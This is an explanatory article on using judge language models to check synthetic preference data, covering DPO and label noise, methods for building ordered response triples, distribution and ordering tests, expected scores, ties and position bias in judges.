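# Checking synthetic preference data with a judge model: score distributions and ordering tests

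## What is synthetic preference data, and what is the judge asked to check?

Preference data is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response is better. Developers use it late in a language model's training, once the model can follow instructions, to make good answers more likely than mediocre ones. In early datasets, a human annotator read two responses and picked the better one. Today the data is often synthetic, which means that a language model writes the responses, and the record of which is better comes either from how the makers produced the responses or from a second model's verdict.

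The response recorded as "better" may be no better than the other, or may be worse. So researchers often have a strong language model, the judge, score the responses, and then check whether the scores agree with the intended order, which is the quality ranking that the makers of the data meant the responses to have. How informative that agreement is depends mostly on whether the intended order existed before the judge saw the responses or the judge assigned it.

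### What training does with a comparison

Developers can train on comparisons in two ways. The older way uses a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of a response. For each pair, training subtracts the worse response's score from the better one's, converts the difference into a probability that the better response is preferred, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the better response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

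Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a shorter method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the language model and measures how much more probable each response is under the model in training than under the frozen copy. The loss is small when the better response has gained much more probability than the worse one, and large when the worse one has gained more.

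DPO gives each update a weight that grows as the model's current preference contradicts the label more strongly, so a wrong label gets the most weight on pairs the model already orders correctly. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a gap of 2 on the scale used above. A correct label on that pair gets a weight of 0.12, while a reversed label gets 0.88, about seven times as much.

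### Why machines write the data, and what a bad label costs

Developers use synthetic preference data mostly to save money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, based on the crowdworker bill from an earlier project, while a synthetic pair costs one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align its model and generated over 98% of the alignment data by machine, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Paying people to verify each synthetic label would cancel much of the savings, so a model tends to do the checking as well.

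Training on reversed preference labels makes a model measurably worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) swapped a random share of the labels in 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result with DPO. A reward model then compared its answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. The model trained on swapped labels had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of the labels swapped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean parity.

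Random swaps are a slightly artificial test, since a model that writes bad data probably makes its mistakes on particular kinds of prompt. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports a similarly rapid decline for DPO when the chance of a reversal depends on the pair, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), which compared three types of noise, found that performance depended on the noise rate and hardly at all on the type. The 2024 paper also found that, below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

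Equally good responses cause a different problem, because DPO still pushes the two apart in whichever direction the label points, even though neither is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. They compared plain DPO with their own method, which damps the update on pairs that look like ties. As the share of ties rose, their method's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This evidence is indirect, because it compares DPO with a method built for ties and not with DPO on tie-free data. It does fit what NVIDIA saw in practice. Some of its rejected responses were good and only slightly worse than the chosen ones, but DPO made the model "unlearn" them because it ignores the size of the difference.

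People are also an unreliable standard for close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Consistency was so low on pairs where they had first called one response "slightly better" that the paper tested models only on the "much better" pairs. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some pairs may have no stable order for a judge to confirm.

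### One prompt, three responses

Most preference data has a chosen response, meant to be the best, and a rejected one, meant to be the worst. Some also has a middle response. The mathematics extends easily to several ranked responses, and Rafailov and colleagues note that a more general ranking model covers this case. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) trains on three responses per prompt, and *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (2024), which deals with models that take images as well as text, uses four. It attributes part of its gains to the smaller gaps between neighbouring levels. A version with five levels did worse, and the suspected reason is hidden noise. That seems plausible, since responses closer in quality are easier to put in the wrong order.

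In one invented triple, the prompt is "My train leaves at 14:35 and takes 50 minutes. Will I be on time for a 15:30 meeting, ten minutes' walk from the station?"

- Chosen: "You arrive at 15:25. With the ten-minute walk you reach the meeting at 15:35, five minutes late."
- Middle: "You arrive at 15:25, so it will be tight."
- Rejected: "You arrive at 15:15. With the ten-minute walk you reach the meeting at 15:25, five minutes early."

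Suppose the makers asked a model for a complete and correct answer, then for a version that doesn't answer the question about the meeting, and then for a copy of the complete answer with an arithmetic error. This triple has an order by construction, meaning that how the makers produced the responses determines their intended order before any judge sees them.

Such an order can still be wrong for two reasons. First, the generating model may not follow its instructions. It may leave out the error it was asked to include, or make one in the answer that was supposed to be correct. Second, the recipe assumes that an incomplete answer is better than a wrong one. A traveller would probably agree here, but in other triples the same recipe might produce a middle response so empty that a reader would prefer the flawed one. Both are reasons to look at the finished responses.

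### The judge and its two tests

A judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare responses. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response at a time, along with the prompt it answers, and gives it a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. *MallowsPO* (2024) reproduces a judge prompt that allows only those three verdicts. The software behind that prompt runs every comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, to guard against position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

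Researchers can use pointwise scores to run two tests on a dataset of triples. The distribution test pools the scores within each group (chosen, middle and rejected) and checks whether chosen responses score higher on the whole than middle ones, and middle ones higher than rejected ones. The ordering test checks, for each prompt, whether the triple's scores follow the intended order. For example, the triple of train answers passes if the judge scores them 9, 6 and 2, but fails if the scores are 9, 5 and 7, because the answer with the wrong arrival time scored higher than the vague one. The ordering rate is the share of triples that pass.

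A failure may come from the judge rather than the data. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. The chosen and rejected train answers share almost all their wording, so a judge may give them the same score.

### Labelling, filtering and validating

The same judge, with the same prompt and scale, can label, filter or validate the data, and the resulting tables of scores look much alike. The three uses differ in how they treat the triple with scores of 9, 5 and 7. A judge that labels the data assigns the order itself, so the answer with the wrong time becomes the middle response. A judge that filters the data removes the triple. When researchers use a judge to validate the data, the triple keeps its intended order and counts as a failure, so validation is the only one of the three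 uses in which the data can do badly.

Synthetic preference data is commonly made by having a model label pairs of responses. Banerjee and colleagues had one model answer each prompt twice under different random seeds, so neither answer was better by design. A second model then compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided which became the chosen response. On average, 91.9% of the votes for a helpfulness pair matched the majority, and 88.1% for a summarization pair. These figures show that the judge's verdicts are stable, but they could be consistently wrong, and the researchers warn that high self-consistency does not imply agreement with people. They compared human annotators with the judge that graded the trained models, but not with the one that labelled the data. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the same model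 to write the responses and rank them.

When a judge's scores decide which response in a pair is chosen and which is rejected, the two score distributions can be far apart because of the selection itself. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes 245,898 pairs used to train the open model family Apertus, each made by taking the highest-scored and the lowest-scored response from a pool. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses average 4.897 and the rejected ones 1.132. This near-perfect separation is weak evidence of a difference in quality, because the same selection rule would produce a large gap even from random scores: if ten responses got random scores spread evenly between 1 and 5, the highest would average about 4.6 and the lowest about 1.4. Much of the separation in the Apertus data is probably real, since the pool mixed responses from models of very unequal capability, but showing this takes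 evidence other than the scores used to select the pairs.

Filtering starts from pairs that already have an order and discards some of them. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, keeps a pair only if the chosen response scores above a threshold and the rejected one below it. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) uses a reward model to filter, with the stated aim of preventing cases where the rejected response is better than the chosen one. This may well be sensible practice, but the ordering rate is informative only if it is measured before filtering. If 700 of 1,000 triples follow the intended order according to the judge, the rate is 70% before filtering and 100% after. It would also be 100% if only 50 triples had survived.

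A judge can validate the order of a preference pair without circularity only if it had no part in setting that order. An order set by how the pair was constructed meets this condition, as does one set by an answer key. For mathematics problems with known solutions, for example, NVIDIA used a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) combines validation and filtering in a single procedure, though it uses lists of options rather than chat responses. The researchers had 146 "ladders", each with seven options in an order fixed beforehand. A language model, GPT-5.5, compared every pair of options on a ladder in both presentation orders, giving 42 verdicts per ladder. Its verdicts reached the required 95% agreement with the intended order on 123 of the 146 ladders. This 84.2% pass rate is a real test result because it could have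 been much lower. The researchers then dropped the other 23 ladders, so the remaining ones show high agreement because they were selected for it.

If a check is used to repair the data, it can no longer test the result, just as when it is used to drop the failures. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* first ranks responses by how they were generated, then refines the ranking with an automatic check. The refined ranking may be better, and a second judge could test it, provided that judge doesn't simply repeat the first check's errors.

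## How are responses produced so that their order is known in advance?

To know the order of two responses to a prompt before a judge sees them, dataset makers deliberately produce one that should be worse. They can have a weaker model write it, have a model answer a slightly different prompt, or put errors into a good answer. Each method relies on an assumption about quality that is false for some prompts.

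### Stronger and weaker writers

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked responses by which model wrote them and which prompt it received. They used LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. These models had not been trained as assistants, so they answered questions helpfully only if the prompt contained example conversations to imitate. The researchers assumed that larger models write better responses, and that responses improve when the prompt has more examples or better ones.

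For each of 10,000 prompts, five set-ups wrote a response. The intended order, from best to worst, was:

- the 30B model with three examples that the researchers had written themselves, with longer and more faithful answers
- the 30B model with five standard examples, taken from earlier work
- the 13B model with three standard examples
- the 7B model with three standard examples
- the 7B model with one standard example

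This order is correct for a given prompt if the set-up that writes better answers on average also wrote the better answer to that prompt. This fails when the large model happens to write a poor answer, or when the question is so easy that both models answer it well. Kim and colleagues admit that their assumptions are "often wrong" for the first reason, and that the resulting noise made training a reward model unstable.

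They also tested the assumptions. Each set-up answered 80 questions, and GPT-4 judged its answers against those of Alpaca-7B, an assistant model built on the smallest LLaMA. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, which gave 160 verdicts per set-up.

| Model and examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one standard | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7B, three standard | 12 | 14 | 134 |
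| 7B, five standard | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 13B, three standard | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 30B, five standard | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 7B, three better | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 13B, three better | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 30B, three better | 77 | 13 | 70 |

Size clearly matters. With three of the better examples in the prompt, wins rise from 52 to 59 to 77 as the model grows. The number of examples hardly matters, since going from one to five gave the 7B model only three more wins. The quality of the examples matters most: the 7B model went from 12 wins to 52 when the better examples replaced the standard ones, which put it ahead of the 30B model with standard examples. So "larger beats smaller" can reverse when the smaller model has the better prompt. (The comparison is indirect, because the two LLaMA models faced Alpaca and never each other.)

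This reversal could not affect the dataset itself, where only the 30B model had the better examples. But the table shows practically identical results for the bottom two set-ups in the intended order, the 7B model with three standard examples and the 7B model with one. It therefore gives no evidence that the labels on pairs made from those two are correct.

Kim and colleagues used two filters to reduce the noise. The first dropped responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response was suspiciously short. The second kept a pair only if a separate reward model, trained on answers from StackExchange, scored the chosen response higher. A reward model trained on the filtered data picked the response that people preferred in 65.2% of pairs from a human-labelled dataset. Without the StackExchange filter the figure was 63.3%, and without the phrase-and-length filter it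 was 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer response (59.4%). The rule of thumb alone therefore seems to have produced quite unreliable labels.

Later work uses a simpler version of the same idea. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) pair each response from a small model with one from the next smaller model in the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 3B with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They rank the larger model's response higher, accepting that the smaller model will sometimes write the better one. In a related experiment, they tested the order by training on it in both directions. An 8B Llama model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 64.3 after learning to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B Llama model, and 63.2 after learning the reverse. The differences are small but in the direction one would expect if the order is right more often than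 wrong, though they don't show how often it is right.

A wider gap in ability between the two models should make reversals rarer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model family, uses chosen responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The larger model also wrote longer responses, so a judge that merely favors long answers would confirm the intended order.

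When a stronger model writes one response and a weaker model writes the other, the gap in quality still varies a lot from prompt to prompt. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examined such pairs for reasoning tasks and selected the 5,000 with the largest measured gap in reasoning quality. Training on those did about as well as training on all 16,500, and in some settings better. Many of the other pairs were probably close to ties.

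### A good answer to a different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) uses one model for both responses but changes the instruction. The model first answers the user's instruction normally, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a modified instruction that is closely related to the original but has a different meaning, and answers that as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction.

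Suppose the user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the modified instruction asks about a white cotton shirt. Good advice for the shirt might include hot water and bleach, which would ruin the carpet. The rejected response is fluent, confident and about as long as the chosen one, so a judge has to detect that it answers the wrong question. This is an advantage over pairing a large model with a small one, where clumsy writing can reveal which response is weaker.

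The order is correct if a good answer to the modified instruction is a bad answer to the original. If the model changes "wool carpet" to "carpet", the answer to the modified instruction may serve the user just as well, or better if it happens to be more careful. The method also assumes that the chosen response is good, although nobody checks it. Wang and colleagues picked 20,582 reasoning prompts because they expected them to be challenging, and on a hard problem the chosen response may well be wrong. The judge must then compare a wrong answer to the original instruction with a possibly correct answer to a different one, and it is unclear which it should prefer. Wang and colleagues claim only that the rejected response is "likely" to be of lower quality.

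Wang and colleagues built these pairs to train a judge. For each pair, they sampled 15 verdicts from the current judge and discarded the pair if none agreed with the intended order. They did this because they needed at least one chain of reasoning with the intended verdict to train on. Passing this filter is very weak evidence that a pair's order is correct, since a judge that picked at random would discard only one pair in 32,768.

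### Errors edited into a good answer

The most direct method is to take a good answer and add errors to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes this method for data about images. A text-only language model edits answers from an existing training set to deliberately introduce errors. The edited answer becomes the rejected response and the original becomes the chosen one.

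With this method, the makers of the data know roughly what makes the rejected response worse, which they don't know when a small model wrote it. The two responses also have almost the same length and style. Researchers who test judges use controlled levels of quality for the same reason. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the longer answer in a pair is at most 7.3% longer than the shorter one.

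The order is correct only if the original is right and the edit makes it worse. Either condition can fail, especially when a text-only editor has no access to the picture. Suppose the original answer describes "a man in a dark coat at a bus stop", and the editor changes "dark" to "navy blue" as its error. If the coat is navy blue, the rejected response is more precise. An edit can also be too trivial to matter or accidentally correct a mistake in the original. The train answers in the previous section avoid these problems because anyone can check the arithmetic and the error changes the advice.

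Models can also improve a draft step by step. The order is then correct only if each revision is better than the one before it.

Dataset makers can be nearly certain of the order if they choose a property that a program can count, but that property may have little to do with quality. Geng and colleagues deliberately chose such a property for a toy experiment, in which the "better" response was the one with more bold section headings. They trained a model to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. The model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned almost every word into a heading. Every label was correct by the dataset's own definition, but a judge asked about helpfulness would have had good reason to disagree with many of them.

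### Three levels taken from a judge's scores

Datasets with three levels often get their order from a judge. *Triple Preference Optimization*, which trains on three responses per prompt, calls the levels gold, preferred and rejected. Its main experiments use data from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 60,000 prompts on four criteria. The researchers took three responses per prompt and required a 0.5-point difference in overall score between adjacent levels. In a second set-up, one 8B model wrote five responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became gold, the second-highest preferred and the lowest rejected.

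*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses three levels, but they are quality labels for the individual responses in ordinary preference pairs. The researchers mapped GPT-4o's scores to "good", "normal" and "bad", with some manual correction, and used these labels to train a reward model. Both responses in a pair can have the same label, so "normal" does not mean a response ranked between two others. Adding the labels improved results on some benchmarks but not others, and the researchers suspect that the coarse machine annotation introduced noise.

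Scoring such data again with the same judge is circular. If GPT-4 again scores a gold response above the preferred one, the result only repeats its first judgment. This is clearest when the judge is deterministic. The Qwen3 model that scored the responses for *Apertus 1.5* ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation from its output, so scoring the pairs again in the same way should return nearly the same scores. Nearly every pair would then pass an ordering test, whatever its real quality.

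Rescoring shows how much a judge's scores vary between runs, but it cannot reveal a consistent bias. For example, three equally good answers might differ in formatting, with headings and bullet points in one, only bullet points in another and plain paragraphs in the third. A judge biased toward formatting could score them 8, 7 and 6, and a dataset built from those scores would label them chosen, middle and rejected. The judge could repeat that order in a hundred runs even though no answer is better than the others.

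A different judge would provide a better test, as long as it doesn't also favor formatting. Another option is to look in the data for responses whose order is known from how they were produced. Olmo 3, for instance, also used a GPT judge to make pairs, and included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates. One can count how often the judge ranks those responses last. Model size is a noisy guide to quality, but it doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

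### Why the middle response is the hardest to build

A rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, so the dataset's makers can lower its quality as far as they like. A middle response has to be clearly worse than the response ranked above it and clearly better than the one ranked below, so widening one gap usually narrows the other.

Adding a middle response makes the judge more likely to get the order wrong, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose the chosen response deserves a score of 8 and the rejected one a 4, and the judge's score for each response has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The judge will score the chosen response above the rejected one 97% of the time. With a middle response that deserves a 6, all three scores come out in the right order only 66% of the time. If the middle response deserves a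 5, the figure drops to 61%.

Kim and colleagues illustrate their rule with three responses: one from the 30B model with five standard examples, one from the 13B model with three, and one from the 7B model with one. Against Alpaca, these set-ups won 39, 17 and 12 of 160 comparisons. The gap between the best and middle set-ups is clear, but the gap between the middle and worst is five wins, which chance could easily produce. A better-spaced triple from the same models would be the 30B model with the better examples (77 wins), the 30B model with standard examples (39) and the 7B model with one example (12). Anyone building a three-level set could run a small trial like this before generating the full data, and choose the middle set-up by its results instead of its model size. They would still be choosing on averages, because win totals don't show on how many prompts all three responses fell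 in order.

Picking the middle response from a pool of finished ones is hard because judges often give responses equal or nearly equal scores. According to *TODO* (2024), which proposes a training method that uses ties, GPT-4 gave identical quality scores to both responses in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs. *Triple Preference Optimization* went from 60,000 prompts to 40,000 when it required gaps of half a point, even though it could choose three responses out of four. The paper acknowledges that two of the three responses often have very similar scores.

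They also tried removing the gap between gold and preferred responses. When trained on 10,000 prompts where the two had equal scores, the model did about as well as with three distinct levels, scoring 51.5% against 52.2% on a school mathematics test and 8.2% against 6.7% on a test of difficult chat prompts. The method trains the model to imitate the gold response and to prefer the preferred response to the rejected one. It never compares gold with preferred, so it can work even if their order is wrong. The results are therefore reassuring for users of the method, but they are not evidence that the preferred responses formed a distinct middle level.

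The makers can vary only one kind of fault, so that they don't have to rank an incomplete answer against a wrong one. For example, the chosen response could have no errors, the middle response one, and the rejected response three. The order is then hard to dispute if the errors are about equally serious, but the responses are nearly identical and the judge may miss the difference.

A single pass mark for all levels can hide a failure between two neighbouring levels. A seven-level ladder in *Incoherent Values?* could pass with two of its 42 verdicts wrong, which is how many errors a judge would make if it consistently reversed one neighbouring pair, once in each presentation order, and got everything else right. With three levels there are only six verdicts, so the same reversal would lower agreement to 67%. Makers of longer scales would have to report each neighbouring pair separately to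 show that every level is distinct.

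## How does a judge model turn a response into a score?

To score a response, researchers send the judge their instructions, the user's prompt and the response. The judge writes back a score, often after a short explanation. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical set of instructions. They tell the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must then explain its view briefly and end with a score from 1 to 5 in square brackets, so that a program can find it.

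A judge model, like any language model, gives every possible next word or digit a probability, and software then picks one. In one example, the user wanted a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the response mostly announced what such a post would cover. The judge gave a score of 3 a probability of 62% and a score of 4 a probability of 38%. If the software always picks the most probable digit, this response gets a 3, the same score as a response for which the judge gave 3 a probability of 99%.

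### The rubric, the reference answer and the scale

The rubric is the list of qualities in the instructions, and it has to match what the makers of the data meant by "better". *TrustJudge* also has separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. With the factuality prompt, a judge might give the chosen and middle train answers the same score, since the middle answer is vague but contains no error. With the coherence prompt, it might give the chosen and rejected answers the same score, since the rejected answer has the wrong arrival time but reads just as well. These ties would lower the ordering rate even if the data had no faults.

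Researchers can also give the judge a reference answer to compare the response with. This probably helps most when a response is hard to assess on its own. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six judge models score 150 items. The students and the models agreed only weakly on summaries, open-ended chat answers and questions about common misconceptions, which the researchers attribute to a lack of context or reference information. In a check of preference data, the chosen response can't serve as the reference, because the judge would then compare that response with itself and almost always score it above the rejected one.

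Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the scale matters. They measured how closely the judges' average scores matched the students', with 1 meaning identical scores. The result was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. I would not read much into this ranking, because it reversed on chat answers, where 0 to 10 did best.

When the same judge scored the same items on all three scales, the average agreement between its scores was 0.95 for toxicity ratings but only 0.74 for chat answers. Ordering rates measured on different scales are therefore hard to compare, even with the same judge.

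### Ties and the expected score

Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, but most judge prompts require a whole number, which makes ties common. Ties are a severe problem for triples, because if a judge gives nearly every response a 3, 4 or 5, a triple is in strict order only when its scores are 5, 4 and 3.

Researchers can avoid many ties by using all the judge's probabilities instead of only the largest. They multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results to get the expected score. For the Hawaii post, the expected score is 3 × 0.62 + 4 × 0.38, or 3.38.

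Suppose a judge scores two responses on a scale from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Response B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

The most likely score is the same for both responses, so the pair fails a strict ordering test whichever response was meant to be better. B's expected score, however, is 0.4 higher than A's. When the test uses expected scores, the pair passes if B is the chosen response and otherwise fails, but the failure then shows that the judge scored the rejected response higher.

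Some providers don't release the probabilities, which is why Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) could not compute expected scores for Claude 3 Haiku in *The Comparative Trap*. Researchers can instead call the judge several times, with each score picked randomly according to its probability, and average the results. One call per response is not enough, because in the example above B would score higher than A only 45% of the time, tie 42% of the time and score lower 13% of the time. With ten calls per response, the gap of 0.4 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and reaching three times takes about forty calls per response.

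In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much the expected score (the mean) improves on the most likely score (the mode). They used four judges and two sets of response pairs with known preferences. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, and MT-Bench has human verdicts on answers to chat questions. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set. When judges scored RewardBench responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without first writing an explanation, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

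Ties explain nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean favoured the right response in 72% of those ties. Since a tie counts as half correct, using the mean to break these ties raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, close to the 4.0 observed. Llama's scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of them, so the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1-point gain.

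A finer scale reduces ties less reliably. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from 9 to 99 possible scores, Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. Perhaps GPT-4o kept giving the same few round numbers. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number produced far fewer ties on the finer scale, where GPT-4o's fell from 16% to 3%.

Some ties are correct, though. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of responses that followed all the same formatting instructions, so neither was better by the stated rubric. Scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs. Expected scores rarely tie exactly, so researchers who use them may rank equal responses by meaningless differences in the second decimal place. *TrustJudge* offers a tolerance setting that treats small differences as ties.

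### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts, including the one for the Hawaii post, require the judge to write an explanation before giving a score. This narrows the range of likely scores, because a comment such as "clear but incomplete" largely determines the number that follows.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much a judge's score distribution narrows when the judge writes an explanation. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When the distribution is that narrow, the expected score carries little more information than the most likely score. Among the prompts that asked for scores, leaving out the explanation gave better expected scores in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when the explanation was left out.

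By contrast, when the judge had to name a winner, explanations usually helped, and small judges often did badly without them. The researchers tried only one explanation prompt per format, with judges from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason at length. They suggest running a small trial with and without explanations before scoring a whole dataset.

### One response, two responses or the whole list

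Pointwise scoring takes three calls per triple, and the scores can be used in both the distribution test and the ordering test. Pairwise comparison takes six calls if the judge sees each of the three pairs in both orders. The verdicts can show whether a triple is in order, but they provide no scores for the distribution test. In a hybrid format, the judge sees two responses and scores both. Listwise judging takes one call, in which the judge sees all the responses and ranks them.

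The best format depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% with pairwise comparison and 88.0% with pointwise scoring, while Llama-3.1-8B did better with pointwise scoring, at 79.3% against 74.2%. Wang, Zhang and Choi think a judge has to be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both responses. They tested listwise judging only with GPT-4o, whose direct rankings matched human preferences on about 86% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 83% for pointwise scores.

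In listwise judging of triples, one response can affect how the judge ranks the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rank three responses, then replaced one of them and asked again. The order of the two unchanged responses reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last in the list, and in 13.5% when it came first. A poorly made middle response could therefore change whether the judge ranks the chosen response above the rejected one.

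### Position bias

Researchers can detect position bias by swapping the order of the two responses and running the judge again. A consistent judge should pick the same text whichever position it is in.

Judges often fail this test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), verdicts were inconsistent after the swap on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot answers that contain advertising, found an average inconsistency of 31.4% across eight judges, and 24.4% for the best of them.

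Another common measure is how far the first response's share of wins is from 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a gap of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others can have a gap near zero and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped.

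The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 points in that test. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second both times, and in one it picked whichever came first both times. A judge's record on a public benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a swap test on the data being checked.

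Like other consistent biases, position bias doesn't show up when researchers repeat a call unchanged. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their verdicts yet had a strong position bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This discards the judge's confidence in each verdict. Suppose a judge gives the chosen response an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the result is a tie, but the average probability is 60% in favour of the chosen response. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, in a format that allowed ties.

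Judging a pair of responses in both orders cancels only the judge's preference for a position in the prompt. A judge that prefers longer responses will prefer them in either order. Pointwise scoring doesn't have this position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time.

### Does comparison make judges more superficial?

Jeong and colleagues argued in 2024 that pairwise comparison amplifies a judge's superficial preferences. When a judge sees two responses side by side, differences in tone and polish are easy to notice and may outweigh a failure to follow the instruction. They tested this on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks good but departs from what the user asked for, and on 358 ordinary pairs from the chat part of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, using expected scores in the pointwise columns.

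| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Pointwise scoring is more accurate than pairwise comparison on every adversarial test but less accurate on every ordinary one. The adversarial gap is 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current judges. In 64 of 100 sampled wrong pairwise verdicts, the judge's explanation correctly described the worse response's flaw, but the judge didn't give that flaw enough weight. Having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's adversarial accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points.

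Tripathi and colleagues found the same weakness in four open models. They took the response that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison and 9% with pointwise scoring. Pointwise scores were still fine enough to register a real flaw. When the researchers made a response break its formatting instructions and then made it sound more assertive, pointwise scoring identified it as the worse one about as often as it had before the assertive rewrite, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply.

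Comparison can separate responses of similar quality when neither has a misleading style. A judge given both responses can detect that one includes a step the other leaves out, even if each would have scored a 4 alone. However, on the equal-quality pairs that often tied under pointwise scoring, the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons and otherwise picked a winner, even though neither response was better.

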